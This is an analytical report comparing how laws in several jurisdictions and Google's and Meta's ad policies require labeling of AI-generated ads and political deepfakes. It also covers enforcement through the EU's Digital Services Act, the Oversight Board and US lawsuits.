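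Article 50 also requires the makers of AI tools to put machine-readable marks in the tools' output. Tools on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. Advertisers got no grace period for labels, but they don't have to label content generated before August 2. The marks should make it easier for platforms to detect AI-made ads, though the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them.

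### The same ad in New York and Georgia

New York's law, in force since June 9, 2026, is much narrower. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a synthetic performer is a digital creation intended to look like a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A company that advertises goods or services must conspicuously disclose any such performer that it actually knows is in its ad. The mattress company knows its ad contains one, so it must disclose this.

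New York's new law doesn't cover a deepfake of a real celebrity, because that person is identifiable. Other New York laws still protect people's likenesses. The new law also exempts audio ads, AI translation of a human performer's words, and ads for films or games that use the performer in the same way as the work itself. A radio ad with an AI-made voice praising the mattress would need no notice in New York, but the EU's rule covers audio.

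New York's law on disclosing synthetic performers in ads applies to advertisers wherever they are based if the ad reaches New Yorkers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Synthetic Performers, Real Consequences* (2026). The law exempts the media that carry the ad. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly give individuals a right to sue, so the state attorney general will probably enforce it.

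The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. At the click rates from the NYU and Emory field test, a label would cost an advertiser that earns $1 per click about $19,000 per million views. So a company with one ad could save money by leaving out the label, even if it were certain to be fined. The text doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each version of an ad counted separately, 20 unlabeled versions would bring $96,000 in fines, and disclosure would be cheaper for most advertisers.

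In New York, Google's setting and Meta's checkbox both put a visible notice on the ad. Neither company lists Georgia as requiring a visible notice, so the label there appears only in the menu.

### The same ad in Asia and Brazil

India puts most of the burden on the platform. Its amended IT Rules have been in force since February 20, 2026 and cover realistic synthetic content showing a person or event that viewers would probably take for real. The mattress ad qualifies, since an invented woman can pass for a natural person. Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on an Indian e-governance portal, sets out three steps that large social media platforms must take before publishing something:

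1. obtain the user's declaration of whether the content is synthetic;
2. use reasonable technical measures to check that declaration;
3. display a clear and prominent label if the declaration or the check confirms that the content is synthetic.

A platform that knowingly allows unlabeled synthetic content may lose its legal protection for what users post, according to Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026). Rijo reports that an earlier draft would have required labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the final rules dropped this requirement.

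The Indian rules refer to users rather than advertisers, but Google treats Indian law as covering ads. If the law does cover ads, Google's setting may not comply on YouTube, because the rules require the platform to get an answer and advertisers can leave the setting blank in at least one Google product. Meta's checkbox has a similar weakness if advertisers can overlook it.

China spreads the duty across everyone involved. The translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) describes rules that took effect on September 1, 2025. AI services must put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible one on content in categories that an earlier regulation specifies. Users who publish AI-made content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and add their own notice, whose wording depends on the evidence:

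- if the metadata identifies the content as synthetic, the notice states that it is;
- if only the user has declared it, the notice states that it may be;
- if the platform merely finds traces of AI, the notice states that it is suspected.

This notice shows viewers how sure the platform is, unlike Google's and Meta's labels. The rules also forbid maliciously removing labels or supplying tools to do so. As an exception, an AI service may supply content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labeling it, but the service must then keep records for at least six months.

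Google's and Meta's main services are blocked in mainland China, so the mattress ad would run on a Chinese platform. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the social network Xiaohongshu had introduced measures to comply with the labeling rules. If those measures work, viewers should see a label on the ad, but their introduction doesn't show how often they work.

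South Korea requires a "virtual person" label on some AI-made content, according to *AI advertising laws around the world* (Miseviciute, 2026), an article on an advertising vendor's blog. South Korea isn't on Google's or Meta's lists of places that require a label on the ad, so the mattress company would probably have to add its own. Brazil isn't on either list. Its general ban on misleading advertising applies to the mattress ad, but a viewer would probably learn about the AI only from the menu.

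The table assumes that the company marks the image on Google and ticks Meta's box wherever Meta offers it.

| Place | Who must label the ad | Label on Google | Label on Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The company or its agency | On the ad | In the menu; on the ad only if Meta now offers this |
| New York | The company | On the ad | On the ad |
| Georgia | Nobody | In the menu | In the menu |
| India | The platform, after asking the company | On the ad | On the ad |
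| China | The AI service, the platform and the company | Service blocked | Service blocked |
| South Korea | Probably the company | In the menu | In the menu |
| Brazil | Apparently nobody | In the menu | In the menu |

### The campaign ad

Some of these results are reversed for the bribery video. Georgia doesn't require campaigns to disclose AI, but viewers there should still see a label because Google and Meta require the campaign to declare the video.

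New York's synthetic performer law doesn't apply, because the campaign isn't selling goods or services and the rival is a real person. An election law that New York passed in 2024 required campaigns to disclose materially deceptive media. The video fits that description, so the campaign has duties to both the state and the platform.

Solender counts four states that prohibit some political deepfakes and 27 more that require disclosure. Minnesota and Texas ban certain deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year, according to *The AI Election Ad Surge* (2026), an opinion article in Campaigns & Elections. In 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a rule on AI in ads.

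A campaign can satisfy Google or Meta and still break state law. Both companies tell political advertisers to obey local law, but a declared deepfake that they accept can be illegal in Maryland. Where a state allows deepfakes with disclosure, a platform's label may not meet the state's requirements on wording or duration. Colorado and Utah also require metadata, which Google's in-stream label doesn't add to the file.

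In India the campaign may not be able to run the video at all. According to Law Web's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026), platforms that let people make or share synthetic content must try to block several categories of unlawful material, including content that misrepresents a person's statements or conduct in a way likely to deceive. The campaign could argue that a large label takes the video out of this category by making it less likely to deceive. Google's general policy accepts declared deepfakes in Indian election ads, but the campaign can't assume that a video that meets Google's policy also meets India's rules.

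The rival would also have a faster remedy in India than in the United States. Platforms there must act within two hours on complaints about impersonation or altered images, and within three hours on orders from courts or authorized officials. In the United States, Senator Ossoff could only ask the super PAC to take its ad down. But two hours gives a platform little time to distinguish deception from satire.

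South Korea changed its election law in December 2023 to ban campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election. Brazil's electoral court banned deepfakes from campaign material in 2024. Google refuses most election ads in both countries. Meta accepts political ads in Brazil but requires advertisers to follow local law, which rules out the bribery video. A campaign that ran it anyway would be unlikely to label it. China has no comparable contest between parties for national office.

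EU law, by contrast, would allow the video with a clear label. The Commission's examples of deep fakes include an AI-made video of someone who resembles a politician giving a speech. The Commission allows lighter disclosure for evidently satirical content, but not for content that viewers might take as information, so an invented confession would need the full label. Stacy Garrity's parody of Josh Shapiro might qualify for lighter disclosure, while the Tooth Fairy in Bruce Blakeman's ad might need no label, because the Commission excludes creatures that plainly couldn't exist.

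| Place | What the law does | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allows the video with a clear label | Refuses it | Refuses it |
| New York | Requires disclosure | Accepts it if declared | Accepts it if declared |
| Georgia | Requires no AI disclosure | Accepts it if declared | Accepts it if declared |
| India | May require the platform to block it | Accepts it if declared and lawful | Accepts it if declared and lawful |
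| South Korea | Bans it for 90 days before an election | Refuses it | Requires compliance with local law |
| Brazil | Bans it | Refuses it | Requires compliance with local law |

### How Google and Meta left political advertising in the EU

Google and Meta refuse the bribery video in the EU because they refuse nearly all political ads there. They adopted this policy in response to the TTPA, the EU regulation on political advertising, which began to apply in October 2025. The regulation requires platforms to publish who sponsored each ad, how much they spent and how they targeted it. It doesn't ban political ads and isn't mainly about AI. In the three months before a vote, platforms may sell political ads only to certain buyers, such as EU citizens.

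Google's *Update to Political Content policy (September 2025)* (2025) sets out a broad definition of a political ad. It includes ads by or for a political actor, unless they are purely private or commercial, and any ad "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum or a legislative process, at any level from local to European.

Google said it couldn't reliably identify all these ads. PPC Land's *Google restricts EU political ads to official communications only* quotes the company on a "lack of reliable local election data". The difficulty is real, because Google can leave most local races out of its own US definition of an election ad, but the TTPA covers even an ad about a village council.

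But a ban doesn't remove the need to identify political ads. Google's ban uses the regulation's definition, so Google still has to find the village council ad to refuse it. It no longer has to collect and publish information about each sponsor, though, and when it misses an ad it can point to the advertiser's false declaration. Political ads also probably earn Google little compared with commercial ones, so the ban cost it little revenue.

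Meta announced its withdrawal in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying with the regulation. Its ban includes ads on social issues, so it affects charities as well as parties. In its guide to the change, Meta gives "Fracking is ruining our community" as an example of an ad about environmental politics, apparently in contrast to one promoting a new electric car. A residents' group therefore can't buy an ad against a drilling project, but the drilling company can still advertise its products. Meta later made an exception for election authorities giving information on how to vote or register.

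In October 2025, after both companies had decided to leave, the Commission published guidance on applying the regulation. It couldn't order them back, because the regulation governs how companies sell political ads but doesn't require them to sell any. Their decision hurts voters as well as campaigns. A new party with few followers loses a way of reaching people who don't already know it, while an established politician can still post to a large audience for free.

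Enforcement in the EU now depends heavily on whether advertisers declare their own ads as political. According to Swipe Insight's *Google updates EU political ads policy with new restrictions starting September 2025* (2025), Google began asking EU advertisers for this declaration in August 2025, and it warns those who break the rule before suspending them. Advertisers then had until March 31, 2026 to answer for existing campaigns, as Briefly's *Google Ads Notices For European Union Political Ads* reports. They could answer "No" once for a whole account, which is convenient for ordinary businesses but also for campaign groups that disguise their purpose.

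Alliance4Europe's study of Hungary's April 2026 election is the best evidence of what has happened since, but failures in one country don't establish how common undeclared ads are across the EU. Google has made that harder to study by ending its EU political ads report, though past data remain available. If Meta rejects a running ad for lacking a "paid for by" notice, its policy is to add the ad to its Ad Library. Researchers can therefore study some of the ads Meta caught, but the library doesn't identify the ones Meta missed.

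Undeclared ads are also less transparent than declared ones. Suppose 1,000 political ads ran in a country before the withdrawal and advertisers declared 900 of them. If those 900 disappeared and the other 100 continued, viewers would see 90% fewer political ads, but none of the remaining ads would have a verified sponsor, a political AI declaration or an entry as a political ad in the archive. Some advertisers who had declared their ads might also start disguising them.

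### Meta's ban in Washington State

Meta made a similar choice in Washington State, where it bars ads about the state's own and local officials, candidates, elections and ballot initiatives, as well as ads about Seattle legislation. Meta gives no reason in the policy, but Washington law requires companies that sell political ads to keep detailed records of buyers, costs, targeting and distribution. The state's attorney general has sued Facebook under that law.

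The ban doesn't cover federal races. A campaign could run the bribery video in Spokane if the rival were a candidate for the US Senate, as long as it declared the deepfake and followed state law. If the rival were running for governor, Meta would refuse both the video and an honest ad about the governor's record.

### Why the same ad gets different treatment

Some of these differences come from the laws themselves. New York requires a notice when an ad shows an AI-generated woman but not when it shows an AI-generated bedroom, and India requires the platform to check what the advertiser declares. An international company can't remove such differences by writing a better policy. It can only adopt a rule strict enough to satisfy every law, and even that fails where one country bans an ad that another allows with a label.

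Some differences between countries exist because a company applies a rule only where the law requires it. PPC Land (2026) describes an AI-edited video that carries a visible label in Paris but only a menu entry in Toronto. Google already has the label and could show it in Toronto or Atlanta. It has chosen not to, although its election rule goes beyond the law. Google could reasonably argue that viewers would learn to ignore labels if they appeared on harmless ads, but it also has a commercial reason to limit labels that may reduce clicks.

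This choice also depends on how each company reads the law. Meta's June list included California and Taiwan. Google's July list included neither, although Google tells advertisers in Taiwan about a local disclosure requirement. In Los Angeles, the mattress ad could therefore carry a visible label on Instagram but not on YouTube, under the same state law.

When a company stops selling political ads in a market, its AI rule for them no longer applies there. In the EU, the campaign can't buy space on Google or Meta for the bribery video, even with a perfect label, or for its honestly filmed ads. Google also stopped carrying political ads in Brazil in May 2024, after the electoral court required platforms to keep a detailed archive of them. Neither the EU nor Brazil asked the companies to leave, but in each place a demand for more transparency led at least one company to stop selling the ads.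 Lawmakers who want to regulate political ads through platforms have to allow for that response, particularly where the market is small or the records are expensive to keep.

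## Who can hold a platform to its own rules

Google and Meta can change a rule, or leave a market, when following the rule becomes too expensive. While a rule is in force, the people who may want to make the company follow it include an advertiser whose honest ad the company rejected, a governor whose faked confession appeared in an ad it let through, and a viewer who lost money to a scam. Their options depend heavily on where they live, and those with the most at stake often have the least power to enforce the rule.

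### Advertisers and the people shown in ads

An advertiser can appeal a rejection, but in the United States the appeal goes back to the company that rejected the ad. An advertiser who loses has almost no other recourse, because Meta's terms let the company reject any ad at its sole discretion.

The DSA gives advertisers in the EU more ways to challenge a platform's decisions. A platform must explain why it removed or restricted an ad and accept complaints about the decision for at least six months. Software can't settle a complaint without supervision by qualified staff. If the complaint fails, the advertiser can go to an independent out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator. People who reported an ad that the platform left up can use the same route.

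These bodies charge users little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to obey the decision. A case can take 90 days. A mattress company with a two-week sale gains little from winning three months later, unless the ad's rejection also counted against its account.

Someone who appears in a deepfake ad can report it to the platform, but in the United States the platform usually has no legal duty to act on the report. Intimate images are an exception. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove them, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The law would help a woman whose fake nude appeared in an ad for a nudify app, but not a governor shown confessing to bribery in a deepfake ad. The governor could sue the group that bought the ad, if anyone could identify it, but a suit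 against the platform would probably fail under Section 230.

### The Oversight Board and the Ronaldo deepfake

On Facebook and Instagram, users can also appeal to the Oversight Board. It takes cases from people whose content Meta removed, from people who reported content that Meta left up, and from Meta itself. Meta must follow the board's ruling on an individual post, but only has to respond to its wider recommendations. Google has no equivalent body.

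The Board's clearest case on AI in advertising began in September 2024, when a Facebook user posted a video with a fake, AI-generated endorsement of the online game Plinko by Ronaldo Nazário, the retired Brazilian footballer. The video claimed that average players could earn more from the game than from ordinary jobs such as teaching, but the link led to a different game. Someone paid to boost the post, which turned it into an ad.

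The Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* reports that Meta's ad review accepted the video, although Meta says the review is designed to check every ad before it runs. The post got more than 600,000 views, and over 50 users reported it. One of them appealed after Meta took no action, but no human reviewer looked at either the report or the appeal. Meta eventually disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules, but left the original post up because disabling an ad didn't prompt a check of the post behind it.

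The Board also said Meta's face matching should have helped, but Meta began testing it a month after the post appeared, which may have been too late for this ad.

The video also carried no AI label. Meta told the Board that the file contained no industry-standard markers and that the user hadn't declared the use of AI. The Board replied that Meta should have labeled the video anyway, because the voice was visibly out of sync with the lips.

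Meta and the Board disagreed most about who should enforce the ban on impersonating celebrities in posts. Meta reserves these decisions for specialist teams because ordinary reviewers might remove a genuine endorsement or apply the rule inconsistently across regions. The Board thought Meta was probably tolerating a lot of fraud to protect a few real endorsements, and that celebrities usually have other ways to get a mistake fixed. It recommended giving ordinary reviewers a list of signs to look for, such as mismatched sound. The Board's argument is strong for crude fakes like this one, but it will weaken as fakes improve, because a reviewer who sees no flaw still has to find out whether the celebrity agreed.

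The Board ruled against Meta in May 2025, about eight months after the video appeared. Meta had already removed the post and given the user a strike when the Board took up the case, so the binding part of the decision changed nothing. In August, Meta wrote in *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) that it was only "assessing feasibility" for the recommendation, though it said it was building face-matching tools for human reviewers.

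While researching the case, the Board searched Meta's Ad Library for "Plinko app" and found more than 3,900 active ads, several of them with similar deepfakes. Getting one post removed took an appeal to the Board, so appeals can't deal with thousands of ads unless Meta adopts the Board's recommendations.

### What the EU can enforce

The DSA comes closest to letting an outsider enforce a platform's own rules. Three of its duties matter most for AI-made ads:

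- A platform must apply its own terms diligently, objectively and proportionately.
- A very large platform, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must keep a searchable ad archive. It has to include the ad, Lewis Silkin (2026) notes, along with who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached in each country.
- A very large platform must assess each year the systemic risks its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

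The European Commission enforces the last two duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. An individual can't make the Commission act but can complain to a national regulator. Complaints that reached the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators formed part of the evidence in the current case against Meta.

| Platform | What the Commission objected to | Status in early December 2026 |
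|---|---|---|
| X | Misleading blue checkmarks, a poor ad archive and obstacles for researchers | Fined €120 million; appeal pending; changes due by about January 2027 |
| TikTok | An incomplete ad archive | No fine; binding commitments, with the last deadlines falling about now |
| Meta | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads | Preliminary findings; no fine so far |

The European Commission's fine against X on December 5, 2025, was the first under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the Commission found X's archive not transparent enough and unreliable to access. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X then had 90 working days to fix the archive.

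X is taking much longer. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised better search, faster responses, more information about each ad and access for researchers' software. The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit the changes. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) gives X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an independent audit.

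X also appealed in February, and *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (BSS, 2026) reports that the appeal continued after the EU accepted the plan. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X before the EU's General Court, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). So a year after the first fine, outsiders still can't rely on a repaired archive.

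TikTok avoided a fine by settling. The Commission had told the company in May 2025 that its ad archive appeared to break the DSA. On the day X was fined, the Commission accepted TikTok's promises to show each ad in the archive in full, as it appears in users' feeds and with its links, to update the archive within 24 hours, and to publish advertisers' targeting choices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* gives deadlines of two to 12 months. The commitments bind TikTok for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026), and the Commission can fine it for breaking them.

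TikTok's settlement may be the more useful of the two cases. An archive that shows ads exactly as users saw them would let researchers check whether an ad carried a visible AI label and help them find political ads that got past TikTok's ban.

The case against Meta is the only one of the three that concerns what ads contain. The European Commission opened it in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on December 3, 2026. It criticized Meta for not adequately assessing certain tactics, including AI-made impersonations of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment. It also found that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Its suggested remedies include verifying advertisers and training human reviewers better.

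Meta rejects the findings and can now inspect the evidence and reply. It says it removed 16 million accounts linked to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Since Meta's revenue in 2025 exceeded $200 billion, the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. That is far above the $1 billion in penalties that Meta's staff anticipated in the documents Reuters obtained, so the case could change the company's calculation about scam ads. The fine against X suggests that the Commission may fine Meta much less than the maximum.

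None of the three cases involves a rule on declaring or labeling AI. The DSA could in principle apply to such a rule, since a platform that promised to label AI-made ads but made no real effort to do so might not be applying its terms diligently. But the strictest declaration rule can't lead to such a case, because it covers political ads, which Google and Meta no longer sell in the EU.

### Suing a platform in the United States

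A viewer who loses money to a scam ad can sue the platform for breaking its own promise, a claim that Section 230 doesn't block. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Facebook users sued over fraudulent ads that other people had placed. A judge dismissed the whole case in 2022, but in 2024 the Ninth Circuit revived the contract claims because they depend on Meta's own promise to "take appropriate action" against harmful content. The court upheld the dismissal of claims such as negligence, which would have made Meta liable as the publisher of someone else's ad.

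The appeal judges did not decide whether that phrase was an enforceable promise, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Suit Over Scam Ads*, and the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the users would fail to prove a breach. The lower court later found a breach plausible. It added that Meta could be liable even if it kept the promise, if it acted in bad faith and deliberately let the scams continue. *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, on Goldman's blog, calls this new territory and warns that Section 230 "may never recover".

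The users have so far won the right to continue their case, but no damages. Their theory covers only promises made to users, and Meta writes those promises. A company that loses such a case can remove the promise for the future. Meta's statement that not all ads made with its AI tools will carry a label would make a contract claim over a missing label very hard to win.

Meta's own AI tools have given plaintiffs a second argument, since Section 230 doesn't cover content that a company helped to create. In *Calise*, the appeal judges held that soliciting and assisting advertisers was not enough, on the facts alleged, to make Meta a provider of the content too. But *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) explains that another court allowed claims for aiding fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment to proceed in 2026 because of Meta's AI assistance to advertisers.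 The test is whether the company "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal. Software that crops a scammer's photograph probably doesn't meet that test, but software that writes a new line promising easy money might.

The ruling accepted the users' allegations for the sake of argument, so Meta can still win at trial. If other courts agree, though, platforms would face more legal risk for ads their own generators helped make than for ads made elsewhere. That would give them a reason to check their tools' output, which labeling ads doesn't require. In September 2026, three more users sued Meta over crypto scam ads, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026).

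### Attorneys general, the FTC and industry programs

States have more resources than a defrauded viewer and don't have to show that they lost money themselves. On October 22, 2026, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over its approach to scam ads (Washenko, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*). The state alleges that Meta profited from scam ads on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). If Meta did help to create the ads, Section 230 might not protect it. The suit is only weeks old and has not yet forced Meta to do anything.

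A state can also sue over what a company says about its rules. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had willfully lied 26 times about subjects including privacy, hate speech and misinformation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The case wasn't about ads, but it shows that a verdict can rest on a platform's public claims about how it polices content.

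The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against any company that deceives consumers, including one that breaks a published promise. It can seek a court order or a settlement that controls the company's conduct for years, and violating the order brings much larger penalties. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier FTC order on privacy.

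The FTC could use the same power against a platform that said it labeled AI-made ads and mostly didn't, but only if the platform had made a definite promise. An investigator could test Google's statement that it always adds a disclosure to the menu when an advertiser uses Google's own AI tools. Meta says its label "sometimes" appears next to "Sponsored", a commitment that is almost impossible to break. The companies' lawyers surely know that a clear commitment therefore carries more legal risk.

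The advertising industry also has its own enforcement program. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a group of advertising trade associations, publishes principles for political ads, with a purple icon that links to information about the sponsor. BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry self-regulation, monitors companies' compliance and can refer a case to a government agency. In *The AI Election Ad Surge*, Divya Sridhar argues that the Alliance's principles could give campaigns a common baseline for sponsor identity, notices, provenance and records where state laws differ.

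A shared standard would help campaigns that want to comply, but Sridhar cites no case in which the program has acted on an AI-made ad. The program's main sanction is referring a case to an agency such as the FTC, so its force depends on whether the agency takes the case up. It is also poorly suited to holding Google and Meta to their AI rules, because its principles mostly concern who paid for an ad, while those rules concern what the ad shows.

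### What an archive can prove

All these routes require evidence, and outsiders get most of theirs from ad archives. The DSA requires very large platforms to keep every ad for a year after it last ran. This includes commercial ads, which disappear from Meta's US library when they stop running. A researcher in Paris could still find the mattress ad months later.

The archives have gaps even when a platform fully complies with the law. As in the United States, they leave out ads that the platform rejected before launch. If the platform removes an ad after it has run, the DSA requires the archive to give the reason but to leave out the ad itself and the advertiser's name. This is sensible, because an archive shouldn't go on displaying illegal material, but it hides the ads that researchers most need to see.

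Suppose scammers submit 1,000 deepfake ads. The platform rejects 700 in review, removes 200 after they have run, and misses 100. The archive would show the 100 missed ads in full, 200 entries with a reason but no video, and no trace of the 700. A researcher might correctly report that every deepfake viewable in the archive had escaped enforcement, although the platform had rejected or removed 90% of those submitted.

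Searching for labeled ads is just as hard. The DSA doesn't require ad archives to include whether the advertiser declared using AI or whether the platform added a label, so an archive can comply fully and still be useless for checking the AI rules. TikTok has promised more search filters, but the Commission's summary doesn't mention one for AI.

The DSA offers one way around these limits. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can ask a very large platform for internal data to study systemic risks. In principle, they could request a sample of rejected ads or the results of Meta's search for third-party AI. The procedure has applied only since October 2025, and a platform can object that sharing the data would reveal trade secrets or weaken its security. In the United States, researchers have no such right and depend on what the companies choose to publish.

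### Whether rules without accountability are governance

Some critics would say that this record settles whether platforms govern AI in advertising. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A rule governs only if someone other than its author can enforce it.
2. Nobody outside Google and Meta can enforce their rules on AI-made ads.
3. Those rules therefore don't govern AI-made ads and are only conditions of sale.

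Outside enforcement seems necessary for a platform to govern fairly and to protect people it has no reason to protect, but not for it to govern. A campaign that declares its deepfake because it can't risk a rejection in October has changed its behavior, whether or not a judge could ever review the decision. Governments that answer to no court still govern, and Klonick's account of platforms as governors with little accountability makes sense only if governing doesn't depend on accountability. But nobody can rely on a rule that the company can waive or delete. Meta's staff let some large advertisers collect more than 500 strikes without blocking them, and Meta dropped ordinary editing from its political AI rule by rewriting a page.

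Outsiders have less power to enforce a platform's rules in the United States than in the EU. American users can sue under a contract theory, but it hasn't yet won damages and probably wouldn't cover a missing AI label. In the EU, the Commission can demand changes and impose very large fines, but so far it has used that power on archives, checkmarks and scams, and each case has taken years.

Defenders of the platforms can reply that the statutes on AI-made ads are hardly better enforced. Most state laws on election deepfakes remain untested, and a court struck down part of California's in 2025. New York's fine for not disclosing a synthetic performer may cost an advertiser less than the clicks it would lose by labeling the ad. If weakly enforced rules don't govern, most of these statutes don't either, and platforms at least check ads before anyone sees them.

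This reply works against anyone who assumes that passing a law brings advertisers under control, but an unenforced law still differs from an unenforced platform rule. A later attorney general can enforce a neglected statute, and Rhode Island didn't need Meta's permission to sue. If Meta stops enforcing its AI rule, Senator Ossoff can complain, but in most US states only Meta can decide to start again.

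## Whether platform rules came before or after the law

Part of the case for relying on platforms to govern AI-made ads is that companies can act faster than legislatures. Whether Google and Meta did so depends on the kind of ad and on what counts as being ahead. There are four useful measures:

- date: which rule took effect first;
- territory: the places and media a rule covers;
- strictness: how much it demands, and from whom;
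- enforcement: whether anyone checks, and what a breach costs.

A platform rule can come later than a law but have a broader scope. Texas passed a law on election deepfakes four years before Google had a rule, but the Texas law applies in one state and only in the last 30 days before an election. Google's rule applies all year in ten countries.

### Political ads

Texas and California passed the first state laws on election deepfakes in 2019. Violating the Texas law can bring up to a year in prison and a $4,000 fine, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. California's law bans distributing deceptive audio or video of a candidate with "actual malice" and an intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters, according to Plural Policy's *AB 2655* (2024). Anyone suing under that law has to prove the distributor's intent, which is irrelevant under Google's rule.

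| Date | Law | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Texas and California pass the first state laws | – |
| April to August 2023 | Washington and Minnesota follow | – |
| September 2023 | – | Google announces its declaration rule |
| November 2023 | Michigan passes a disclosure law | Google's rule takes effect; Meta announces its own |
| January 2024 | – | Meta's rule takes effect |
| Rest of 2024 | 15 more states pass laws; California adds new ones | – |
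| 2025 | Six more states pass laws | – |
| June 2026 | 31 states now have laws | Meta starts detecting third-party AI |

When Google announced its rule on September 6, 2023, four states, including Texas, already had laws on election deepfakes. By the end of 2025, 26 states had them, so 22 acted after Google.

Google and Meta both announced their rules while the federal government was considering its own. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, was weighing new rules when Google made its announcement, according to Axios' *Google to require disclosure for AI in election ads*. Meta announced its rule on the day of a House hearing on deepfakes, as Klepper (2023) reported in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads*.

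The companies may have hoped to prevent stricter rules, but they were also responding to ads that campaigns had already made. In April 2023 the Republican National Committee released an ad with AI-made scenes of the country after a second Biden victory. In June, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign shared AI-made images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci. The committee labeled its ad before Google or Meta required it to.

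In one sense, the platforms were ahead of the law in geographic reach, because Meta's rule applied worldwide from its first day. State laws can cover more media, including television.

California tried to be stricter than the platforms. The California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 2655* (2024) describes an early version of a bill that would have made large platforms use "state-of-the-art, best available tools" to find deceptive election content, then block or label it. Google and Meta were mainly asking advertisers to declare it. The bill became law in September 2024, but a court struck it down before Meta began its own search for third-party AI in ads, a search that leads only to a label in a menu.

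Neither the law nor platform rules clearly lead on enforcement. A Texas prosecutor can seek a prison sentence, but Google can stop an ad before anyone sees it. Google told Axios that an advertiser whose ad it rejected could upload the ad again with the proper disclosure, so a first violation might delay the ad by only a few days.

### Commercial ads

For commercial ads, the law came before the platforms' rules. The platforms took some early steps, but none had a rule that required advertisers to tell viewers about AI use and applied to every AI tool.

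| Date | Law | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | China requires visible labels on some synthetic content | – |
| 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act, with disclosure duties to follow | Google requires a metadata tag on AI images in product listings; Meta labels ads made with its own tools |
| September 2025 | China's broader labeling rules take effect | – |
| December 2025 | New York's synthetic performer law passes | – |
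| February 2026 | India's labeling rules take effect | – |
| June 2026 | New York's law takes effect | Meta detects third-party AI but moves its labels into a menu |
| July 2026 | – | Google launches its AI label setting |
| August 2026 | The EU's disclosure duty takes effect | – |

Google's label setting arrived a month after New York's law took effect and more than four months after India's rules did. Because Google did not exempt AI labels from its limits on text overlays until July, an advertiser who wrote a legally required notice into an image in June could, in principle, have complied with New York's law while breaking Google's image rules.

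The month New York's law took effect, Meta moved the labels for its own AI tools into a menu, though it offered some advertisers a visible label where local law requires one. Viewers in New York could therefore still see a label on the ad, while those in Ohio lost one that Meta had once promised voluntarily.

Platform rules still cover more territory than the laws, since Google's menu disclosure appears in places with no AI labeling law. The laws are stricter, because the EU and New York require a notice that people will see. They also set fines, while Google relies largely on advertisers to be truthful.

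### Signs of influence in either direction

A rule can follow a law without being a response to it. The best evidence of influence is a document in which one side cites the other as a reason. In its July 2026 notice, Google says the new labels help advertisers comply with "emerging AI transparency regulations" and names the EU, India and New York. Google also puts the visible notice on ads only in those three places, as one would expect if the laws were the reason for it.

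Google's 2023 announcement of its declaration rule for political ads cites no law, so any link to legislation has to be inferred from the wording. Google required a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee used the same phrase in its analysis of a bill on AI in political ads. But US regulators had used that phrase for decades in rules on advertising and campaign disclaimers, so Google and California's lawmakers could both have taken it from there.

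Less common wording is better evidence of borrowing. Google exempts synthetic content that is "inconsequential to the claims made in the ad". Hawaii passed its law in July 2024, ten months after Google's announcement, without that exemption. Its law instead depends on whether a reasonable viewer would believe the fake, and whether the distributor recklessly ignored the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes. Google's rule contains neither test. If Hawaii's lawmakers looked at Google's policy, they took little from it, although a proper check would compare all 31 states' laws.

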